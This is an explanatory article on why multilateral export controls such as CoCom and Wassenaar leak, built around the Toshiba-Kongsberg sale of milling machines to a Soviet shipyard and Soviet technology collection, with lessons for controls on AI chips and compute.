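# Why multilateral technology controls leak, and what this implies for compute governance

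## What are multilateral technology controls, and how can they leak?

In a multilateral control regime, several states agree on which technology to restrict, and each applies the restrictions through its own laws. Most of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine that cuts pump parts can also cut submarine propellers. Western states ran the first large regime, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), against the communist states from 1949 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has operated since 1996 with a larger and more varied membership. CoCom slowed but never stopped the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc, and since 2022 the United States has had similar trouble keeping advanced AI chips from China.

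States coordinate because a control that one country applies alone may only move the sale elsewhere. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the US export control agency, compared acting alone to "damming half the river", as quoted in Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that the US Congress has justified working with allies as a way to stop buyers from freely getting the same goods from another source and to keep US exporters from losing business to competitors whose governments are laxer.

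### One machine, from the factory to a foreign buyer

Suppose a US firm builds a computer-controlled milling machine and wants to sell it to a pump maker in Brazil. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Other governments organise the work differently, but the main steps are similar.

An exporting firm starts with the control list, the agreed list of goods, software and know-how that need an export licence. Its entries are technical. Whether the list covers a machine tool depends partly on how many of the tool's axes can move together under program control, and the entry excludes machines that can make only crankshafts or dental prostheses. Listing a machine lets a government refuse its export, but the exporter works out whether the machine is on the list. BIS (2020) tells exporters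 to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The government is therefore relying on the seller's word. A seller who passes off an advanced machine as an older model may never have to apply for a licence. Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines in the Toshiba and Kongsberg sale of the early 1980s as older models outside the CoCom lists.

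If the machine is on the list and its export to Brazil needs a licence (the government's permission for a given export), the firm applies and BIS can refuse. This is the strongest check in the chain, because an official reviews the deal before anything has moved. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat, governments may weigh the destination, the security of the surrounding region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end user and the stated end use. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, which excludes freight forwarders and other middlemen. The end use is what that person does with the goods, in this case cutting pump parts.

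An official in Washington cannot see the pump factory. In a 2018 filing, BIS said the main documents its licensing officers use to judge an end user include an import certificate and a statement by the buyer, which can be a letter on company paper. In one version of BIS's wording, the buyer certifies that it will use the goods as capital equipment in a named country and will not re-export them, and that the facts are true "to the best of our knowledge". One signature can cover every application by the same exporter for four years. Under BIS's rules, a name and address printed on the letterhead are not evidence of who signed, where the goods will end up or what they are for. The statement is backed by the threat of fines, prison and exclusion from US trade, which should worry a real pump maker much more than a shell company set up for one purchase.

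Many applications do not need even this letter. Outside China, the requirement in BIS's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* applies to certain major military equipment, so a civilian machine tool can be licensed without the letter. A licence exception also lets a firm ship a listed item without applying for a licence if the deal meets set conditions, and the firm initially judges whether it does.

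Customs officers can still stop the crate at the port if the papers look wrong. Once the machine is in Brazil, the pump maker decides where it goes next. If it sells the machine to a firm in a third country, the sale is a re-export, a shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. US rules still apply to the machine abroad. BIS's *What is a reexport?* explains that they also cover some goods that no American firm made, such as foreign products in which controlled US parts account for more than 25 percent of the value (10 percent for countries that Washington designates as supporters of terrorism) and certain foreign products that depend on US technology. A rule by which one state restricts sales that foreign firms make in other countries is called an extraterritorial control.

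The United States therefore has the legal power to refuse a re-export even after it has approved the original export. But it can use that power only if the owner asks for permission, and an owner who means to break the rules has no reason to ask. Galeev and Sastry note that the United States was also the only CoCom member that controlled re-exports, and the regime often had no way to track goods once they had left the manufacturer.

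### CoCom and Wassenaar

CoCom began in 1949, the same year the United States passed its own Export Control Act. It grew to 17 members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against trade with the Soviet bloc. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate the control lists, which covered computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A secretariat of about 30 people worked from an annex of the US embassy, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). A sister committee, ChinCom, handled China from the Korean War onwards and applied stricter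 limits to it than to the Soviet Union until members dropped the difference in 1957.

CoCom had no power to enforce its controls. Each member wrote the agreed lists into its own law, issued its own licences and chose how much effort to put into catching offenders. The committee had some say over individual sales, because a member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask it for an exception. Very little of this happened in public.

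CoCom's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. In December 1995 they and other states, including Russia, agreed on a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they met. It started work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, with a small secretariat in Vienna. According to the secretariat, the members meet in full about once a year, take all decisions by consensus and keep their discussions confidential. They maintain one list of weapons and another of more than 1,000 dual-use items, and each government decides for itself which exports to license.

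The sharpest difference between Wassenaar and CoCom is that Wassenaar has no named target. Under the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". CoCom's members knew which states they wanted to keep technology from. Wassenaar's members have agreed on which technologies are sensitive but not on which states are dangerous, and one member, Russia, is among the states that several others most want to restrain.

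A shared list has no legal force in a country until its government copies it into national law. In the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), the letter W marks entries that come from Wassenaar, and other letters mark those from the separate regimes for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. The copying takes time. At their December 2025 meeting, Wassenaar members revised entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The European Commission updated the EU's list to match these decisions in September 2026, about nine months later. The same update added some advanced computing chips, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported.

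### How technology gets through

A leak is any path, lawful or not, by which someone obtains or uses a controlled technology that the controlling states wanted to deny them.

Diversion is unlawful leakage, in which goods go to a forbidden user or use, usually under false papers. The Brazilian pump maker may be a front, or a real company that secretly resells the machine. Galeev and Sastry list shipment through third countries and falsified end-user declarations among the regular ways of evading CoCom controls.

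The machine can also get through legally. One member of the regime may license a sale that the others would refuse. If another member has already refused the same sale, this is called undercutting. The buyer gets the machine, and the firm that obeyed its own government loses the order. The sale may also fit an exception in the rules, or the machine may fall just below the control's performance threshold.

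A buyer refused by every member of a regime can try a supplier outside it. The obvious one today is China, which has become a key producer of semiconductors and quantum computer components and, according to a diplomatic source in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), has never applied to join Wassenaar. When Wassenaar's members revise their control lists, one test for keeping an item is whether buyers can get it from states outside the arrangement. This test keeps the lists realistic but shortens them as outside suppliers catch up.

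Chip controls can leak through remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network and no chip crosses the customer's border. Milling machine sales have no real counterpart to this. Export licences for hardware apply to shipments, so remote use goes uncontrolled unless a government also regulates the service. Galeev and Sastry list cloud services, and data centres in countries such as Malaysia, among the possible ways around US chip controls.

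These paths call for different remedies. More investigators and better tracking would make diversion harder, but they would not stop a sale that a trade ministry has knowingly approved.

### Three recurring gaps

Behind most leaks lies at least one of three weaknesses in the way states build and run these regimes.

Firm incentives are the gains and risks that determine whether a company sells, checks its customers or ignores possible violations. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba had refused Soviet requests for its machines but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

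National discretion is a member government's freedom to decide what to license and how strictly to enforce controls. According to The Star, William Reinsch, then the US under secretary of commerce for export administration, told a Senate hearing in 2000 that Wassenaar's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat".

A licensing carve-out is an exemption or threshold that allows controlled technology to be exported legally. In 1972, during the easing of Cold War tensions known as détente, President Nixon's officials let the American firm Bryant Grinder supply Soviet industry with machines for making very accurate ball bearings. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its missiles.

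The gaps make one another worse. France's failure to hold its own firms to the rules changed Toshiba's calculation, so weak enforcement in one country affected a commercial decision in another. Supply from non-members fits this scheme least well, because a buyer could still turn to them even if every firm inside the regime were honest and every member enforced the rules strictly.

### Compute as a thing to control

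Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from advanced AI chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Compute governance means using control over compute to influence who can develop or run powerful AI, and how.

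The argument for controlling compute rather than data or algorithms rests on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes big data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical object, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Compute is quantifiable, so a rule can set a number and an inspector can check it. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (printing circuits onto silicon). Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who can build it, and enforce rules on those who do. They also list diversion, evasion and circumvention among the problems that compute controls may provoke.

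Their first property holds better for data centres than for chips in transit. Unlike a large cluster, a crate of processors is easy to hide, and Galeev and Sastry quote the researchers Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, who observe that "BIS does not know where exported AI chips are". Excludability is also limited, because it concerns who can take possession of a chip, and remote access lets people use chips they don't possess.

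The US has controlled exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains that Washington has relied on its own law and on understandings with one ally or a few at a time, above all those whose firms make chips or chipmaking equipment. Washington did not build the controls through Wassenaar, where Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists. The chip controls are therefore only partly multilateral. Governments do not have to bring doubtful sales to a common body like CoCom's committee in Paris, and how much each ally restricts depends on what Washington can persuade or press it to do.

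## Why did Toshiba and Kongsberg sell to Soviet shipyards?

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk sold machines to a Leningrad shipyard in violation of CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine was a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and Kongsberg was an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state. Both were reputable firms, but they badly wanted the order and had good reason to think that no official would compare their paperwork with the goods.

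### The deal

The sale began in late 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes the model the buyers chose, the MBP-110, as two storeys high, weighing 100 to 120 tonnes and able to cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across. The machine could move along nine axes at once, an axis being one direction in which the tool or the workpiece can travel or turn. CoCom's rules allowed two, or three with permission from the exporter's government.

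The Soviet side also required Kongsberg to supply the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the machines. It required both firms to deliver equipment of a quality they could not lawfully export to the Soviet Union.

Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts from 1981. In the main one, Tekmashimport bought four milling machines with five years of service and spare parts. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export agent, signed it instead of Wako Koeki because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of export control officials. Two more contracts covered Kongsberg's controllers, which Toshiba Machine was to fit before shipment. The last two gave Wako Koeki finder's fees, one from each manufacturer.

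The four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Wicken puts Kongsberg's share at about $2 million. Toshiba Machine delivered the machines in 1983 and early 1984, and staff from both firms travelled to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad to install them and train their operators. In a second sale, which King's College London dates to April 1983, Toshiba Machine supplied four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg. The shipyard had all four running by late 1984.

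### What the officials saw

When Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for an export permit in May 1981, it named a different machine from the one it was selling. The application was for a TDP 70/110, described as a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Two axes fell within CoCom's limit, so MITI did not need to ask the committee in Paris for an exception. Wrubel reports that Toshiba's sales brochures listed no such model and that none of MITI's inspectors questioned the application. No other ministry reviewed MITI's licences. Japanese newspapers later made the unproven allegation that MITI staff had advised Toshiba Machine on ways around the rules.

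Norway's Trade Ministry already knew the product name on Kongsberg's applications. Kongsberg had designed a controller called the NC2000 for the Eastern market, and in 1977 it gave the ministry a list that described the controller as outside the embargo. Wicken found that Kongsberg's later applications simply referred to this list, without saying how many axes a given unit could control. The units for Toshiba Machine were also called NC2000, but they could control nine axes. Officials were also inclined to trust Kongsberg because it was a large state company.

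Customs officers in both countries checked only the paperwork because neither service could physically inspect complex exports. Inspection might not have helped much. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, the two firms downgraded the machines before shipment, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. For the second sale, Toshiba Machine called its five-axis machines "drilling machines", and MITI let them through without question.

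The engineers' travel was another clue. Wrubel notes that Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install them. That was a lot of travel for simple two-axis tools, but no official was responsible for comparing it with the permit.

### How the sale came to light

The case began when Hitori Kumagai, whom Wako Koeki had dismissed as its Moscow representative, wrote to CoCom in December 1985 and described what he knew. Japanese officials alleged that he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues, though the two accounts may both be true.

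The Japanese and Norwegian governments learned little from the exporters themselves. When MITI investigated in early 1986, Toshiba Machine's employees lied to it and destroyed documents. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a retrospective by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, records that a US under secretary of defence took fuller intelligence to Tokyo in December 1986. The Japanese government rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. When the United States raised the matter at CoCom in January 1987, Norway's Trade Ministry reread Kongsberg's export applications, which the company had written to look lawful, and, as Wicken reports, found nothing in them to suggest a violation.

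The firms' reputations also protected them in Washington. The CIA officer recalls that a senior Defense Department official at first said he knew Kongsberg and it was clean, but changed his mind because of the evidence.

The story reached the American press in March 1987. At the end of April, Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and seized two roomfuls of evidence. Norwegian police also confirmed the American claims that spring, and Japan admitted the violation soon afterwards. So the authorities established the facts only when police used search powers that a licensing office does not normally have.

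### Why the firms said yes

Kongsberg's Data Division, which made the controllers, had rarely made a profit. By 1981 its managers were selling off parts of the business and the parent company was threatening to close the rest. A Norwegian state prosecutor said the division took the illegal orders to save itself, and its sales manager said it would not have won the Toshiba order if it had followed CoCom's rules. Wicken values the four orders at 16 million kroner, about 7 percent of the division's 1982 sales of 232 million. The division still closed in 1985.

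CoCom's rules also barred Kongsberg from selling its strongest products to the East. The company could not compete with the big manufacturers in simple controllers, so it specialised in controllers for complicated machines. Its salesmen, some of whom spent more than 100 days a year in Eastern Europe, knew their Soviet customers well, and those customers kept asking for more. Many European engineers regarded the embargo as an American device for holding back competitors. Norwegian politicians were encouraging trade with the East, and Norwegian law did not make it a crime to break CoCom's rules, only to give the ministry false information.

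The police inquiry showed that the Toshiba order was part of a longer pattern. Investigators examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987 and judged that the sales of 112 broke the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reported that most went first to firms in other Western countries, which attached them to their own machines and exported the machines.

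The total includes 32 programmable controllers from a period when CoCom's members had not agreed whether the lists covered them, and the police did not blame Kongsberg for those. It also includes 55 three-axis units that Norway could have licensed if Kongsberg had asked. Wicken judged that 17 units took Soviet production beyond what the rules would have tolerated. Three of them, plus a repair shop, went to a power equipment factory at Volgodonsk as part of a much bigger order, and Kongsberg probably feared losing the whole contract if it held them back.

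Toshiba Machine's motives are less well documented. Lawyers hired by Toshiba Corporation found that the subsidiary's top management had knowingly authorised the sale. The managers do not appear to have been seeking unusually large profits. According to Wicken, American observers saw no sign of such profits and were struck by how ordinary the deal looked, since it was not routed through a third country.

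### The French sales

Toshiba said it made the sale because French firms were already selling similar equipment. Some employees told the lawyers they had felt justified because other countries were breaking the rules.

Between 1974 and 1976 the French firm Ratier-Forest, later Forest Line, supplied five-axis machines for cutting ship propellers, turbine blades and propeller models to customers including the same Baltic shipyard. Kongsberg made the controllers. France had not brought the sales to CoCom. When a CoCom working group discussed them in 1976, France argued that the embargo did not cover the package as a whole, but the Americans and British disagreed. Wicken suggests that the French may have relied on a gap in CoCom's lists, which at the time covered numerical control but possibly not the newer computerised kind.

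This defence was arguable in 1976, but it became much weaker once the meeting had settled that the embargo covered computerised controllers. Yet in 1981–83 Kongsberg sold ten more five-axis controllers for Forest Line machines and deceived the Norwegian authorities to do it. Kongsberg therefore had good reason to believe that rivals were selling, since it could see the French trade in its own orders.

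The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that its workers saw Forest Line machines in the Soviet Union while installing Toshiba's in 1983. This was two years after Toshiba Machine signed the main contract, so it cannot explain the decision to sign. Forest Line's parent company replied that it knew of no such sales and that any irregular ones must have dated from the 1970s.

In April 1988 French authorities announced that they had arrested four people under an anti-espionage law, including the heads of Forest Line and its parent, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* reported. American intelligence had tipped off the French about sales of heavy milling equipment suited to aircraft parts. Solomon (1989), in *French Firm Eyes Technology Transfer to Soviet Union*, adds that prosecutors charged a fifth man with espionage. France had defended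 the firm's earlier sales in CoCom a dozen years before the arrests.

### How much quieter did the submarines become?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and propellers make noise. US politicians claimed that the new machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. A Pentagon official cited by Wrubel estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to restore its lead. Other estimates of the cost started at $1 billion, and King's College London gives a range of up to $100 billion, but none of these estimates seems to have had a firm basis.

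The best evidence that the sales had a large effect is the timing. One US government source told the Los Angeles Times that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". A report also described a noisy submarine that American boats followed into port and that came out much quieter some time later, as one would expect after a change of propeller.

Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that their noise halved about every three years. At that rate a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years, but the first Toshiba machines had been running for less than four years when Congress took up the case. If the twentyfold figure is right, the earlier trend cannot explain it. But several new submarine classes introduced in these years also had changes to their hulls and power plants, and one of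 the quieter classes, Oscar, dates from 1981, before any of the machines had arrived. The US Navy secretary attributed much of the improvement to the spy John Walker, who had told Moscow how well the Americans could hear its submarines.

Experts in Norway and the United States also seem to have agreed that Soviet industry could already make quiet propellers by hand. The US Navy still finished many of its own that way. But handwork is slow, and the Soviet fleet had around 300 submarines. The Norwegian government therefore thought the machines did damage mainly by letting the shipyard make good propellers faster and in larger numbers. The public record is poor, but this seems the most plausible reading of it, and it means the sale was militarily serious but not the sole cause of the quieter fleet. Wrubel reports that US officials came to think the smaller five-axis machines had cut the submarine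 propellers, so the nine-axis machines may not have been the ones that mattered.

The people who supplied the larger damage figures also had uses for them. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's information to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology.

### The punishments

In May 1987 the Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for one year. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's exports. The government also barred C. Itoh, which seems not to have known about the deception, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. It sent a warning letter to Wako Koeki, which did know.

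A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in March 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the main sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the arrests. The parent company's chairman and president had already resigned in July 1987, though Toshiba Corporation maintained that it had known nothing.

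Norway had the same trouble with time limits. Its two-year limit for prosecuting export control violations expired on 4 June 1987, a day after the police finished their first investigation. By then prosecutors had charged only one person, Kongsberg's sales manager, with giving the ministry false information. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company, including the Moscow office, and barred people who had worked on sales to the Eastern bloc from future jobs with the firm. Both countries then raised their maximum prison terms to five years, and Norway proposed extending its time limit to ten.

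The US Congress threatened far larger penalties. In 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The Christian Science Monitor estimated that sanctions could cost Toshiba up to $4 billion a year in sales. *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited congressional aides who put the possible total at $20 billion. It also reported new allegations that Toshiba Corporation itself had sold chip-making technology to Eastern Europe. A CIA officer thought the evidence was strong but not conclusive, Toshiba denied the allegations, and a Pentagon spokesman said the department believed the deals had not taken place.

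The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argued that if the United States punished firms after their own government had investigated them, other allies would be less willing to cooperate. Most members of Congress thought harsh penalties would warn other exporters. The trade act of August 1988 was a compromise. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and excluded their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period, but Toshiba could keep selling televisions and computers to Americans.

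### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a firm cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. A forbidden sale brings in V, of which a share m is profit. The firm thinks there is a probability p that the authorities will catch it and impose a penalty costing F. It keeps the profit either way. The sale then pays if

m × V > p × F

and the break-even chance of detection is m × V divided by F. Below that chance the firm gains, on average, by selling.

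Toshiba Machine's two contracts were worth $28.1 million. Its margin is not public, but at 20 percent its profit would have been $5.6 million. The chance of being caught at which the firm would break even depends on the penalty it expected.

| Expected penalty | Cost to the firm | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's maximum fine at the time, three times the value of the exports | $84.3 million | 6.7% |
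| The US maximum for companies in 1987, five times the value | $140.5 million | 4% |
| Profit lost through the one-year Japanese trade ban (20% of $100 million) | $20 million | 28% |
| Profit lost in one year of US sanctions on the Toshiba group (20% of $4 billion) | $800 million | 0.7% |

A profit margin of 10 percent halves the results in the first two rows, and a margin of 40 percent doubles them. The margin cancels out in the last two rows if the lost sales were as profitable as the Soviet ones.

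A Japanese manager in 1981 would have known about the fine and could have guessed at a trade ban. He could hardly have foreseen that American legislators would smash a Toshiba radio in front of television cameras, because most CoCom violations caused little political fuss and this one became public during a bitter dispute over Japan's trade surplus. The political backlash would have been the strongest deterrent, but nobody would have considered it when deciding whether to sell.

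The chance of paying the fine was also low. Kongsberg had been selling doubtful controllers since 1974 without trouble, and the authorities had to catch the exporter within three years in Japan or two in Norway. If Toshiba Machine had a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum Japanese fine, its expected penalty would have been $4.2 million, less than its $5.6 million profit. At 10 percent, the expected penalty would have been $8.4 million, more than the profit.

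### What changes when rivals sell

In the simple model, where a firm weighs only its profit against the fine, rivals' sales don't affect its decision. French sales did not change Toshiba Machine's profit or the Japanese fine, so the firm's excuse that rivals were selling too could explain its decision only if the model included another factor.

One candidate is the firm's reluctance to do harm. Suppose Toshiba Machine's managers would have given up $3 million to keep the machines out of Soviet hands. With a 5 percent chance of the fine, they should refuse the order, because the expected fine of $4.2 million plus the $3 million exceeds the $5.6 million profit. But if they think there is an 80 percent chance that a French firm will supply equivalent machines if they don't, refusing would prevent the harm only one time in five, so it is worth just $0.6 million to them. The total cost of selling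 falls to $4.8 million, and they should accept. With these figures, they should sell whenever they put the chance of a rival sale above about 53 percent.

Rivals' sales can also lower a manager's estimate of p. If the French have sold for years without being punished, the manager may conclude that enforcement is weak everywhere, and in this example a drop from 10 percent to 5 percent is enough to reverse the decision. Refusal also becomes more expensive if the rival wins the customer's later orders, as Kongsberg feared would happen at Volgodonsk.

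All three effects depend on the rival offering something comparable. Forest Line's earlier machines had five axes and Toshiba's first four had nine, so the French precedent is a better excuse for the second Toshiba sale than for the first. Such an excuse is also easy to make up afterward, especially with $4 billion a year at stake. Still, the Norwegian police evidence supports the claim that the French sales took place, and the regime's failure to punish them gave other firms a reason to take its rules less seriously.

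### Recent penalties

US penalties in three recent technology cases were larger in dollars than the maximum Japanese fine in the Toshiba case, but most were not larger as a share of the sales.

In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of unlicensed sales to the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. BIS estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. In the model, a penalty of twice the profit makes a forbidden sale worthwhile whenever the chance of paying is below one half. Seagate doesn't fit a model of concealment well, though, because it sold fairly openly and argued that its drives fell outside the rule. For Seagate, p was mainly the chance that BIS would disagree and act. The case also runs against Toshiba's story about rivals, because it shows that competitors who comply can make cheating more profitable.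 The two other main hard drive makers had stopped supplying Huawei, which left Seagate with all of Huawei's hard drive business.

Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million for selling roughly $45 million of products and services to a Chinese military university. The university was on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which controlled exports need a special licence. At the same 20 percent margin as before, the sales would break even if the chance of being caught were about 6 percent. But software costs very little to copy, so the margin may be higher. At 80 percent, the break-even chance is about 26 percent.

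In 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, through its South Korean subsidiary. The fine was twice the value of the goods, which is normally the largest civil fine the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose. With a fine of that size, a seller would break even on an illegal sale if the chance of being fined were 10 percent at a 20 percent profit margin, or 25 percent at a 50 percent margin.

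Assuming equal profit margins, the Seagate and Applied Materials penalties were milder than Japan's maximum fine in 1981, and the Cadence penalty was only slightly harsher. The chance of being caught, p, has probably changed more, at least for a large American company with auditors, export lawyers and years of stored email. We can't estimate p from the settlements, because they cover only the sellers whom the authorities caught.

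### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the seller can pay the fine. Wako Koeki brought the parties together, knew about the deception and collected fees from both manufacturers, but its only penalty was a letter. A similar go-between with a fee of $500,000 and only $300,000 that a court could seize would have a break-even chance of detection above 100 percent. It would gain from the deal even if it were certain to be caught, and doubling the legal fine would make no difference. Only a personal penalty for its owners, such as prison, or a check that stops the deal beforehand would change the outcome. Middlemen who can close one company and open another are always in this position.

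This explanation also overlooks differences in incentives and knowledge within a firm. Kongsberg's Data Division faced closure if it lost orders, while most of the harm from exposure would fall on the parent company and the Norwegian state. Employees who expect to lose their jobs anyway have more reason than the owners to take a gamble that might save those jobs. Managers may also leave before a sale is discovered, as the division's former head did when he moved to another company. At Cadence, according to US prosecutors, employees in China hid the customer's identity from colleagues, including those responsible for export compliance. Head office may have weighed the risks of illegal sales correctly without knowing that one was taking place.

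Toshiba Corporation had a similar problem. It owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine, so it stood to receive about half the profit from the Soviet contracts but faced nearly all of the threatened loss in the American market. After the scandal, it required its 300 or more subsidiaries to get its approval before selling strategic goods, which gave the decision to the company with the most to lose.

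## How else did the Soviet bloc get controlled technology, and did it matter?

Unlike Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, most makers of the controlled equipment that reached the Soviet bloc apparently did not know who their customer was. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reports that manufacturers had rarely taken part in diversion knowingly and had often been its victims. Soviet agencies got the equipment partly through spies and partly through traders who bought Western machines for companies in third countries.

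### The shopping list

Soviet collectors worked from requests by the engineers who wanted the technology. A weapons designer would ask his ministry for a foreign component or document. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw Soviet weapons development, would approve the request, set aside money for it and assign it to one or more agencies. In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tests memory chips. The collectors obtained one and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work. By then the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year and setting aside about half a billion roubles annually for them, worth roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power.

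Directorate T, the scientific and technical branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence service, did the KGB's share of this work. It had about 1,000 officers, of whom nearly 300 worked abroad in groups called Line X. Most had scientific training, and they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. Military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, and it probably met at least twice as many requests from five important defence industries as the KGB did. East European services also collected for Moscow, which paid them partly in weapons, according to a CIA report reprinted by the Congressional Research Service (1982).

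Much of the collecting needed no secrecy. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, and NASA papers were the best unclassified source on aerospace. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996) describes a group of senior Soviet computer and electronics managers who got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American chip and computer firm to the itinerary, too late for the Defense Department to object. The visits were legal, and export licensing did not restrict what they saw.

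### The Farewell documents

Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy under Nixon and Reagan, recalls that in the 1970s he and a few colleagues suspected an organised Soviet programme, but the officials who set intelligence priorities replied that there was no evidence of one. The evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whose job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected. He volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and he photographed some 4,000 KGB documents. They named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981. The Soviet authorities discovered Vetrov's spying after he killed a fellow KGB officer, and they executed him in 1983.

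The documents covered the programme's results as well as its aims. Weiss concluded from them that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives a much lower figure for the VPK programme as a whole, with about a third of requests fully or partly met each year. The two may be compatible. If every outstanding request had a one-in-three chance of success each year, the share of a given year's requests met after three years would be

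1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70 percent

and the average wait would be about three years. The real chances must have varied a great deal, since a conference paper is easier to get than a missile part.

NATO governments used the names to expel or expose about 200 officers and their sources. Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed as a result. That may be too strong, because the Pentagon's white paper projected that Soviet collectors would meet more than 5,000 requests in 1981–85, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years.

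At Weiss's suggestion, the CIA also used the Soviet shopping list for sabotage, arranging for Line X to obtain products that looked genuine but would later fail. Weiss reports that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. The story that doctored software blew up a Siberian pipeline is less certain. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* reports that a former KGB officer confirmed there was an explosion but blamed ordinary negligence.

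### Buying through third countries

Espionage suited blueprints and single samples. To equip whole factories, the Soviet Union ran a separate trade programme that bought or diverted chipmaking machinery in bulk. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a CIA official who pointed out that such equipment could not be taken out of the country in a diplomatic pouch. In one year in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, among other things.

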